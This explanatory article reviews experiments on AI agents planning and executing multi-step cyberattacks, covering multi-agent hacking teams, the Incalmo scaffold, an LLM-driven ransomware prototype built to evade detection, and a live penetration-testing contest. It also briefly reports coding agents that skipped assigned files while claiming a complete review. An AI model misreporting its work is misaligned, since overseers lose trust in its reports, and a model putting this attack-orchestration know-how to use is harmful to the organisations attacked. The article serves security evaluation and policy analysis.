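# AI coordination of cyberattacks: what experiments and predictions have shown, and how far they generalise

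## What it means for an AI to coordinate a cyberattack

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into computer systems without the owner's permission, usually to steal data, spy, extort money or cause damage. Some attacks involve little more than one deceptive email, but taking over a company's network requires dozens of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Until recently, people had to choose nearly all of these actions. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and government institutes have tested whether AI systems can choose them as well as carry them out.

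The experiments test agents. An agent is an AI model, in practice a large language model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses software tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing its next step. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and memory and can divide the work among several copies of the model.

### The stages of an attack

Security professionals picture an attack as a chain of stages. The American defence company Lockheed Martin developed the best-known version, a seven-step model described on its web page *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*. In reconnaissance, the attacker studies the target's staff, websites and software. In weaponisation, the attacker prepares a malicious file or program that fits a weakness there, and in delivery, gets it to the target. In exploitation, the attacker's code runs, because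 of a software flaw or because somebody was fooled. In installation, the attacker leaves something behind so that access survives a restart. Command and control is the channel through which the attacker steers the compromised machine. The last stage, actions on objectives, is whatever the attacker came to do, such as copying files or locking them for ransom. A defender can break the chain at any stage. ITPro's *What is a cyber kill chain?* explains that staff training may stop an attack at delivery, and tight limits on administrator rights may stop it at exploitation.

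Attackers often repeat these steps. The first host (a single computer or server) they get into rarely holds anything valuable, so they use it to reach other hosts inside the network, which security people call lateral movement. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, works through a ten-step scenario modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers begin quickly and with little stealth, sending malware to many people and taking what data they can. Then they decide whether a victim is worth more effort. If so, they switch to tools that are harder to detect, steal passwords and move to a second host, where they start collecting data again.

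In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AI matters most where it makes a slow or difficult stage of an attack much easier. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time or skill. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months, so automating even part of that search can help an attacker more than speeding up a stage that was already quick.

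### Four things called coordination

A single agent can coordinate an attack in the sense of putting many steps in order. It has to decide what to do after each result, drop dead ends and remember the goal. Irregular based *CyScenarioBench*, a set of private attack scenarios, on the observation that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or repair their own errors. In SOLVE+, Irregular adds as many as two points for planning and orchestration to a difficulty score that normally runs from 0 to 10. The company calls this its current best estimate. The scale measures difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for models.

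Working across many hosts also requires an agent to keep an up-to-date picture of the network. It has to track which password opens which machine, which parts of the network can reach each other, and whether an action on one host will set off an alarm that closes another. An agent could carry out thirty steps on a single server without needing any of this information.

Coordination can also mean directing several agents. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, plans the operation and hands out tasks. This allows parallel work and keeps each agent's job small, but it adds a new way to fail, since the agents depend on each other's messages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted such messages. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams arranged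 in a hierarchy or a sequence completed about 3%, because no other path carried the correct information. Those were general tasks, not attacks. Irregular lists teams of cooperating models among the things CyScenarioBench does not yet cover properly.

Finally, an attacker can run an operation against many targets at once. This may involve hardly any coordination in the everyday sense, since a hundred copies of an agent can attack a hundred companies without communicating, but it still matters to the victims. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it lets attackers do what they already could, but faster and more often.

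An experiment can demonstrate any of these without the others. A report of an AI "swarm" might describe an orchestrator with specialised helpers inside one network, or unconnected copies.

### Degrees of autonomy

Operations also differ in how much the AI does without people. At the low end, the AI only advises, while a person asks what to try next, types the commands and judges the results. Further along, the AI executes under direction, running the tools itself while a person picks the goals and approves important steps. At the high end, there is no human in the loop, meaning the operation continues without anyone having to choose or approve anything.

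*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) divides this range into five levels according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to an older ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own for self-driving.

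When an AI executes an attack script instead of only advising on it, a novice no longer has to understand the script to use it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, will write such scripts on demand and run them. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes real attackers in the middle of the range, who had turned from operators into supervisors. They selected targets, reviewed what the agent had found and approved further action.

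Claims of full autonomy need checking against what people did. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examines XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws that topped a public leaderboard. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, yet their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops a competing tool, applies the strict standard that anyone who can veto the output is part of the system. The review also served to satisfy the leaderboard's policy on automated tools, so it does not prove that XBOW needed human help. A fair test is whether the operation would have continued without people. Even then, people may have chosen the target and built the scaffold beforehand.

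### From single tasks to whole chains

Most early tests of AI hacking used capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string of text, the "flag". They need few resources to run and are easy to mark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, relied on them too, then began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several hosts made for practising or testing attacks and defences. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI made this change because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack involves dozens of linked steps across several hosts.

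An AI's chance of completing a whole attack can be far lower than its chance of completing any one step. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as it does in "The Last Ones", a company network that AISI simulated. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing the attack is *p*³².

| Success rate per step | All 32 steps, one try each | All 32 steps, one retry allowed at each |
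|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A model that gets 90% of steps right would complete this attack about once in thirty attempts. Raising its per-step reliability to 99% would make success about twenty times as likely, though the same gain would look modest on a benchmark of single tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to give the longest chain that a model with per-step reliability *p* can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%.

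The right-hand column of the table shows how much recovery helps. If a step fails one time in ten and the agent may try it once more, both tries fail one time in a hundred. Allowing one retry at each step therefore raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% and the whole attack's chance of success from 3% to 72%, even though the model is no better at any single action.

This only works if the agent notices that the step failed, the failure did no lasting harm, and the second try has a real chance of avoiding the same mistake. There is reason to doubt that agents notice, at least in older systems. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research and web-browsing questions. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88%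 of those, no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, and an AI model did the labelling, so these figures don't show how often agents recover in general. But they suggest that the information needed for recovery was often available.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Real steps are not independent, and the dependence can push the true figure either way.

A model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as they received the words. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The best model in their main comparison was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier answers, its later accuracy fell further.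 Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect. The strongest current models work that way, so the finding is less relevant than it was, although adding numbers is also much more forgiving than attacking a network that someone is actively defending.

Success can also cluster by network. If an agent succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time on an easy half of networks and 80% of the time on a hard half, its average is still about 90% per step. But it completes the 32-step attack about 48% of the time, rather than the 3% expected if every step had a 90% chance of success, because its failures are concentrated on the hard networks.

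Steps also differ in difficulty. If 31 steps each have a 99.9% chance of success and one has a 20% chance, the overall chance is about 19%, the same as for 32 steps at 95%. But allowing one retry at each step raises it to only 36%, compared with 92% for the equally difficult steps, because the hard step still fails most of the time. Real networks may also offer a way around the hard step, which the formula leaves out.

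Researchers have used test results to study whether an AI agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This length is called the model's time horizon. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's data roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for every minute a human would need. Ord read this as a sign that tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed, and that agents recovered badly from mistakes. A later analysis by Gus Hamilton changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as the task proceeds.

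*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that METR's curves cannot support that conclusion. If some tasks are easier than others, the long tasks that agents complete will tend to be the easy ones, so the pooled risk will appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task. Zhao also analysed repeated runs of the same task, which are more informative, and found some evidence of rising risk for five frontier models in METR's older data but an ambiguous result in the newer data. So nobody can yet infer from a time horizon how long a task an agent could complete with 99% reliability. Ord reports that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in their estimates of that length.

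How reliable an AI agent needs to be depends on the attacker. An agent with a 3% chance of success is of little use to a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry, but a criminal gang that will take any victim could run it against 1,000 companies and expect about 30 successes.

### How a test can differ from a real attack

Most differences between a test and a real attack make the test easier, but some make it harder, because real attackers can spend more than a tester's budget and can step in when the agent gets stuck. Eight questions help in judging any particular result.

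- Was the flaw planted? In a puzzle or a range the designers have normally made sure that a way in exists. On a real network there may be none that the agent can find. For contrast, AISI staff spent two weeks using models to search a staging copy of the institute's own cloud platform, where nobody had planted anything, and found several real problems.

- Was access given? An agent that starts inside the network skips the early stages of the chain. Access can also be accidental. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already achieved against the same target.

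- Was anyone defending? An active defender is a person or program that watches the network and responds during the attack. Many companies also run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each host that records activity, raises alerts and can block an attack. The ranges in AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have.

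- Did noise cost anything? Those ranges carried no penalty for setting off alerts either. An agent that can blunder about freely gets all the retries it wants, and retries are worth a great deal. On a defended network a failed attempt may lock an account or bring in the security team.

- Were safeguards on? Developers train models to refuse to help with attacks and monitor for misuse, so a test of raw capability may not show what an ordinary customer could do. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI makes this point itself and tests safeguards separately. A low score can mislead as well. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), a ranking by an American consultancy, marks the models that refused to attack without special authorisation from their provider.

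- How large was the token budget? Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the budget caps how many an agent may use in one attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million on its ranges and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. Failure under a small cap may only mean that the agent ran out of room.

- How many different networks were tried? Ten attempts on one range measure how consistently an agent beats that range. They reveal little about the next network, which may be one of the hard ones.

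- What counted as success? It might be full control of the network, the average number of steps completed, or one win in ten attempts. It also matters who keeps the score, since agents misreport their own work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in most of those runs claimed a complete review or kept quiet about the gap. Booz Allen (2026) avoided the problem in a test of 18 models by scoring them on what the network's own logs proved they had done.

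## The first laboratory experiments, 2024 to August 2025

### One agent, one website

The earliest experiments tested a single agent against a single website. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built working websites, sealed them off from the internet and planted 15 flaws in them. The agent had a web browser, a command line and six public documents about web hacking, but nobody told it which kind of flaw to look for. It had five tries of up to ten minutes at each flaw, and one successful try counted as a success for that flaw because an attacker only has to get in once.

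With GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, the agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73%) and succeeded in 43% of individual tries. With GPT-3.5, it exploited one. Fang and colleagues also tried eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but none exploited any of the flaws.

If the five tries had been independent, a 43% success rate would have produced at least one success on about 94% of the flaws. The actual figure was lower because the failures were concentrated on certain flaws, including four on which the agent failed every try. The agent also tended to stay with its first idea. On one flaw, if it did not start with the right type of attack, it never tried that type later.

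Two months later, the same group, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, moved on to flaws in real software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) used 15 published flaws from academic papers and CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A "one-day" flaw is publicly known but not yet patched by the target. An agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when it could read their catalogue descriptions, and 7% (one of the 15) when it could not. Every other model tested exploited none, as did the standard scanning programs.

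In 2024, GPT-4 was far better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. That gap has since narrowed a great deal. According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the company's frontier model from two months earlier at finding flaws in code.

### A team with a planner

The Illinois group tried to solve the problem of finding flaws by using more agents. They thought a lone agent struggled because its record of what it had seen grew too long for the model to handle, and because it was bad at going back to start a new line of attack once it had followed one. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) divided the work between three kinds of agent.

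A planner explores the website and decides which pages and kinds of flaw look promising. It passes instructions to a team manager, which picks one of six specialists. Four of them each handle one class of web flaw, one operates a scanning program, and one is a generalist. Each has its own tools and documents. When a specialist finishes, the manager reads the record of its run and either sends it back with more detailed instructions or calls another specialist. The manager switches between kinds of attack, so a specialist never has to.

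In one published run, for example, the target was a program for managing website content. The manager sent in the first specialist three times. On the first attempt it stopped early, on the second it found a flaw other than the catalogued one, and on the third it found the catalogued one too. The next specialist found nothing in three attempts. By then the manager had identified the administration page as worth examining, so it assigned a third specialist to that page alone. This specialist exploited a second catalogued flaw on its first attempt.

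The researchers tested the team on 14 flaws in open-source web software. With GPT-4, the team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries and succeeded in 18% of individual tries. These rates were 2.0 and 4.3 times those of a lone GPT-4 agent, respectively. But a lone agent that could read the description of the flaw had 1.8 times the team's success rate over five tries.

These ratios are consistent with about 13 successes in 70 tries for the team and three in 70 for the lone agent or, counted by flaw, six against three. The team was probably better, but these numbers are too small to expect the factor of 4.3 to hold on another set of websites.

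The 14 flaws were "zero-day" only in the sense that they were new to GPT-4. All had public catalogue entries, but they appeared after the cut-off date of GPT-4's training data, and the researchers made sure that the agents did not look them up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) wrongly describes them as "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities". The researchers also kept only flaws that they could exploit themselves, so every flaw was known to be exploitable, and they gave the agents login details where an attack required an account. Two of the team's failures suggest that it would do worse with less help. In both, no specialist reached the flaw because its address was hard to discover from the website.

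Zhu and colleagues put the cost of a successful exploit at $24.40 with AI, compared with roughly $75 for a human expert's time, and expected the AI cost to fall. Newer models have since surpassed the main result. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, attackers and defenders can now automate the discovery of unknown flaws at scale.

### Networks of 25 to 50 hosts

A website is usually only an attacker's entry point to a larger network. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, ran the first systematic test of whether models could continue an attack from there. For *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, they built MHBench, a set of ten simulated networks with 25 to 50 hosts each.

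Two of the networks imitate those of companies hit by well-known cyberattacks. One copies the layout, services and flaws of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company whose customers' data was stolen in 2017, and the attacker has to copy files from 48 databases. The other is inspired by Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the attacker has to reach 15 machines that control physical equipment. The remaining eight use common office layouts or simpler shapes, such as a chain in which each host holds the password to another. None of the networks has Windows machines, previously unknown flaws or anyone defending it.

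Singer and colleagues first gave three leading models a command line and the usual attack tools. Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had five tries at every network. Only Sonnet 3.7 had any success, copying 11 of 25 files from one of the chain networks. PentestGPT, an older system that suggests commands for a person to type, achieved nothing, although a researcher typed in everything it suggested.

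To find out why, the researchers drew an attack graph for each network, a map of the situations an attacker can reach and the actions that lead from one to the next. The Equifax graph has 246 situations. Even in their best attempts, the models reached 1–30% of the situations on these graphs. On the two networks that the researchers analysed command by command, 47–90% of commands were irrelevant to any workable attack. For example, the models tried to guess passwords or attacked services that had no flaw. The models got 6–41% of the relevant commands wrong, and a small error could end the attempt. If a badly specified scan missed a flaw, a model might give up on that host when it only needed to correct the scan and run it again.

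The researchers then put a layer of software called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model now chooses from five actions instead of writing commands. It can scan a network, search a host for information, move to another host, gain higher privileges on a host, or copy data out. Programs with no AI in them carry out these actions. For example, if the model chooses to move to another host, Incalmo checks which flaws it has found on that host, looks for a matching exploit in its library and runs it.

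Incalmo also includes two services that the model can consult before deciding what to do next. One records every host, password and flaw discovered so far, and the other works out which routes those discoveries have opened.

With this layer, models reached at least some of the attacker's goals on nine of the ten networks and all of the goals on five. Claude Sonnet 3.5 emptied all 48 Equifax databases in 54 minutes. On the Colonial Pipeline network, the successful attacks took 12 to 18 minutes. The most expensive attack cost about $15.

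Those results count the best of five tries, on the reasoning that an attacker can start again. Only one model reached every goal in all five tries, and it did so on only one network. On four networks the models achieved only partial success, often because they stopped after reaching a single goal, even though Incalmo could have shown them other routes. The tenth network required a second scan from inside, which no model carried out.

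The researchers had added all nine exploits in the library by hand, and these were exactly the ones MHBench required. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary of the work that some of the tools were made with these scenarios in mind, and that anyone who wanted to threaten real networks would have to add others. So the experiment showed that a 2025 model could plan its way through an undefended network if somebody had already solved the technical problems.

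Singer and colleagues did not expect newer models to succeed on their own, writing that "incremental updates will not fundamentally change the results". Within about a year, this proved wrong for at least some of the networks. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had copied all the simulated personal data from the Equifax network using only standard, freely available tools.

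In Anthropic's step-by-step comparison, Sonnet 3.5, without Incalmo, searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped before it found the target. Sonnet 4.5 scanned the target, identified the program running there and wrote, from memory, a working exploit for a published flaw in it. It then found the keys to the databases and reached the databases through the web server. But Anthropic reports that it succeeded in only two of five tries and that, without the toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in this later test.

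The Equifax flaw is also unusually easy to remember, since people have been writing about it since 2017. We therefore can't infer from Sonnet 4.5's success there how it would do against an obscure flaw. The result still matters to any organisation that is slow to install updates, which was Equifax's mistake.

Progress on these networks continued. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on eight undefended MHBench scenarios for an hour each. The model completed whole attack chains on at least two of them, while a smaller model captured no flags.

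### Ransomware 3.0 and PromptLock

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so the attacker can demand money. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype at New York University to see whether a language model could run such an attack on a machine the attacker had already entered.

Normal ransomware contains prewritten attack code, whereas the prototype contains plain-language instructions, which it sends to a model, and then runs the code the model returns. The model checks the result and, if the code failed, corrects it for another attempt. Because the model writes new code each time, each copy behaves slightly differently, which makes the program harder for security software to recognise.

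The program surveys the machine, picks out valuable files, attacks them and writes a ransom note. Ordinary code fixes the order of these four phases, so the model does not plan the operation as a whole. The model's main tactical decision is whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files.

The researchers ran the prototype ten times each on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each run used a new set of 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI. Eighteen months earlier, every open-weight model had failed against the Illinois group's websites.

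The models surveyed the machine and chose the form of attack successfully almost every time. The code they generated succeeded in 65% of runs when it had to steal files, 85% when it had to encrypt them and 95% when it had to destroy them. The smaller model identified only 63% of the sensitive files and the larger model 69%, and both found fewer than half on the industrial controller. The paper's step-by-step success rates look generous, because it scores the larger model at 100% for choosing targets on the controller, where that model found only 48% of the sensitive files.

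The larger model often refused to read the files it had identified. On the company server, it completed that step in only one run out of ten. Its runs still continued, and most ended with encrypted files and a personalised note. In this design, a failed step did not necessarily stop the attack, unlike in the simple formula, where every step must succeed.

The experiment tests only part of an attack. It begins with a foothold and omits lateral movement, privilege escalation and EDR evasion, the stages that would be hardest on a defended company network.

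During testing, the researchers uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files. The Slovak security firm ESET found it there, named it PromptLock and, on 27 August 2025, announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. The New York team then explained that the code was theirs, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

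ESET did not know where PromptLock came from, but its announcement already called the program a proof of concept (ESET 2025). The story that a security firm mistook a university project for a criminal weapon, as people often retell it, is therefore half right. In its update of 3 September, ESET took the news that PromptLock was a university project as support for its view, and still counted the program as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program does not work outside the laboratory.

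The mix-up is still a reason to be cautious about early reports of AI attacks. A malicious program found on a scanning site shows that somebody built it but is little evidence that anybody has used it. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, Google's analysts have since observed attackers using malware that calls language models while it runs.

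### Did the scaffold do the work?

Singer and colleagues concluded that the Incalmo layer mattered more than the size of the model. Small models with Incalmo reached every goal on five of the ten networks, while larger models without it did not reach every goal on any of them. On this view, the people who wrote the scaffolds deserve most of the credit for the early successes.

The experiments partly support this. Several researchers removed parts of their scaffolds to see which mattered, and performance usually fell sharply.

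| Study | Part removed | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Documents and detailed instructions | 73% of flaws | 13% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Planning structure, leaving specialists chosen at random | 42% of flaws | About 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Specialists, replaced by one general hacking agent | 42% of flaws | About 21% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Documents | 42% of flaws | About 34% |
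| Singer and colleagues | The five high-level actions | Some goals on 9 of 10 networks | No goals on any network |
| Singer and colleagues | Access to the network record and route finder | Varies by model | Some success on 1 to 5 fewer networks |

For the test in the fifth row, the researchers took away the five high-level actions and left the models with 19 lower-level ones that included the same exploits. All nine models failed completely. Access to the right exploit was therefore not enough, and the simpler set of choices offered by the high-level actions did help.

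Another test suggests that the system depended on the hand-written programs. Singer and colleagues kept the five actions but replaced the programs that carried them out with further copies of Sonnet 3.5. When they replaced all the programs, the system reached no goals on the three networks they tried. When they replaced only one at a time, it could still reach some goals on all three, depending on which one they replaced. Sonnet 3.5 could plan a multi-host attack but could not yet do all the technical work the plan required.

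With the scaffold held fixed, results depended on the model. In the website experiment, GPT-4 exploited 11 flaws and GPT-3.5 exploited one, with the same tools and documents. In a later revision of their paper, Zhu and colleagues ran their team of agents on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and neither exploited anything. No scaffold in these studies made up for a model that was too weak. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4.5 later did the work itself that Incalmo had done for Sonnet 3.5.

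It is fair to say that success on MHBench in early 2025 came from the scaffold and not the model, but this is not true in general. A scaffold can supply abilities that a model lacks, and its advantage shrinks as models acquire them. Results like Incalmo's therefore have some value as a forecast of what models could later do without the scaffold. They don't indicate when that would happen, and Sonnet 4.5 had not yet managed it on five of the nine networks.

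The effects of two other factors are easy to mistake for those of the model or the scaffold. The first is the information given to the model. *RangeFactory* (2026), which tested four newer models on attacks through successive layers of a network, found that a map of the network helped them only modestly. Telling them which services and known flaws they would meet, and giving them the necessary passwords, improved all four substantially. Even with that help, surrounding the target with many irrelevant machines cut their success by about ten percentage points. Incalmo supplied some information of this kind, which an attacker on an unfamiliar network would have to gather.

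Results also depend on how much computing the agents can use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the token budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of levelling off. The 2024 agents worked under time limits as short as ten minutes, so some of their failures may have been due to those limits.

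The question also matters in practice, because a good scaffold takes skill to build but is easy to copy. Singer and colleagues planned to publish Incalmo while restricting its exploits to those that MHBench needs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught on its own service, but it suggests that orchestration still matters even though models have improved.

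### Do several agents beat one?

The Illinois result is the best early evidence for teams, but it is weaker than its headline suggests. One try by the team could contain many smaller tries, because the manager might send in three specialists, three times each, while the lone agent had no manager to restart it. But the team did not win by spending far more. Its runs cost $4.39 on average, compared with $3.52 for the lone agent in the group's earlier study of known flaws.

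Extra agents did not help by themselves. When Zhu and colleagues removed the planning structure and chose specialists at random, the success rate per try fell to a thirteenth of the full team's, which is consistent with one success in 70 tries. The single agent's rate is consistent with three. With so few successes, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that six uncoordinated specialists did better than one ordinary agent. The gain came from the manager, which kept track of what had failed and decided what to try next.

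Incalmo's tests are consistent with this. A team with a Sonnet 3.5 planner and Sonnet 3.5 helpers achieved nothing because the helpers could not reliably do their tasks. Each helper had only ten exchanges to complete an action, so a higher limit might have produced a better result.

The original reasons for using a team should weaken as models improve. A model that can keep track of a long investigation and drop a bad idea without help has less need of a manager. Sonnet 4.5's successful attacks on the Equifax network are a small piece of evidence for this, because the model went from the first scan to the stolen data with a command line and no specialised toolkit.

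Teams also have advantages that do not depend on the model being weak. They can work in parallel and leave routine work to cheaper models, and a new agent can approach a problem without its predecessor's mistaken assumptions. However, corrupted messages can severely impair a hierarchical team, as the earlier experiment showed. A team is therefore likely to help most on targets that are large and easy to divide. The 14 websites were neither. This is one reason why a later trial was a more relevant test. In late 2025, researchers ran ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system, on a live network.

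## The first evidence from live networks, late 2025

The laboratory experiments ran on networks that researchers had built, but late in 2025 two publications described AI agents at work on networks that other people were using. On 13 November, Anthropic disclosed that a group of spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Four weeks later, researchers from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI published the results of a contest between AI agents and professional hackers on a university network. The contest had public rules and scores, but all the contestants had permission to be on the network. Nearly everything the public knows about the spies' unauthorised campaign comes from Anthropic.

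### A contest with permission

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten of these professionals and several AI agents to find and exploit flaws in a large university's computer science network. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, identifies the university as Stanford.

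The network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 sections. Anyone on the internet could reach seven of them, and the other five required the university's private connection. Most hosts ran Unix, alongside some Windows machines and internet-connected devices. Nobody had planted flaws or removed the thousands of machines that were of no use to an attacker, so the network tested the ability to find weaknesses better than the simulated networks of 25 to 50 hosts did.

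Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. Four of them had found serious flaws in software with at least 500,000 users. People and agents worked from identical machines and had student-level accounts on the network.

The researchers built a multi-agent system, ARTEMIS, because they thought existing agents lost track of long jobs. ARTEMIS first draws up a long list of tasks and subtasks. A supervisor, the orchestrator, works through the list, takes notes and starts sub-agents. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions, including the tools it may need and the limits it must stay within. ARTEMIS can create whatever sub-agent a task needs, whereas the Illinois team of 2024 had six fixed specialists.

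When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor sends a sub-agent to examine it and carries on with other work. At most eight sub-agents ran at once, and the average was just under three. Before ARTEMIS submits a finding, another component, the triager, checks that it is within the rules and not a duplicate, tries to reproduce it and rates its severity. The triager sends any finding it can't reproduce back to the supervisor.

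Agents often declare themselves finished with time left. When the supervisor did this, ARTEMIS summarised the progress so far, cleared the supervisor's working memory and started a new session. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten.

They entered two versions. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, the mixed version, used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and rotated the supervisor role among five models from three companies.

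### How ARTEMIS came second

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. It also earned points for technical complexity, based on how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each rated from 1 to 10. A contestant who exploited the flaw received *D* + *E* points, while one who only confirmed that it existed received *D* − 0.2*E*. A critical flaw with *D* = 2 and *E* = 8 was therefore worth 18 points if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed.

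| Place out of 15 | Contestant | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed version | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
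| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version's high place depends little on the formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. But it does depend on very few findings, because only 5.2 points separated it from third place and each of its five critical findings was worth more than eight points. Lin and colleagues ran each version once and acknowledge that their sample was too small for proper statistical tests.

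The contestants also did not all start from the same point. The winner had done a lot of research on the network before receiving a machine to work from. ARTEMIS may have had help too, since the researchers designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing its approach with that of the professional who came third.

The scores also suggest that ARTEMIS did not exploit everything it reported. Exploiting all nine flaws would have earned the mixed version 58 points for complexity, but it received 41.2. The formula gives exactly that score if it confirmed but did not exploit two of its critical findings, an outdated login service and a weakness in the department's name servers.

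People who cite the study often merge the two versions. The mixed version came second and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that the researchers estimate for a professional, based on average American salaries. The GPT-5 version came seventh and cost $18 an hour. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told Congress in December 2025 that the agent had outperformed nine out of ten participants "at a fraction of the cost", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Going by the study's hourly figures, he combined the rank of one version with the price of the other. His claim is easier to defend if the agent's cost is compared with what the study actually paid participants, which was $200 an hour for anyone who worked just the ten hours.

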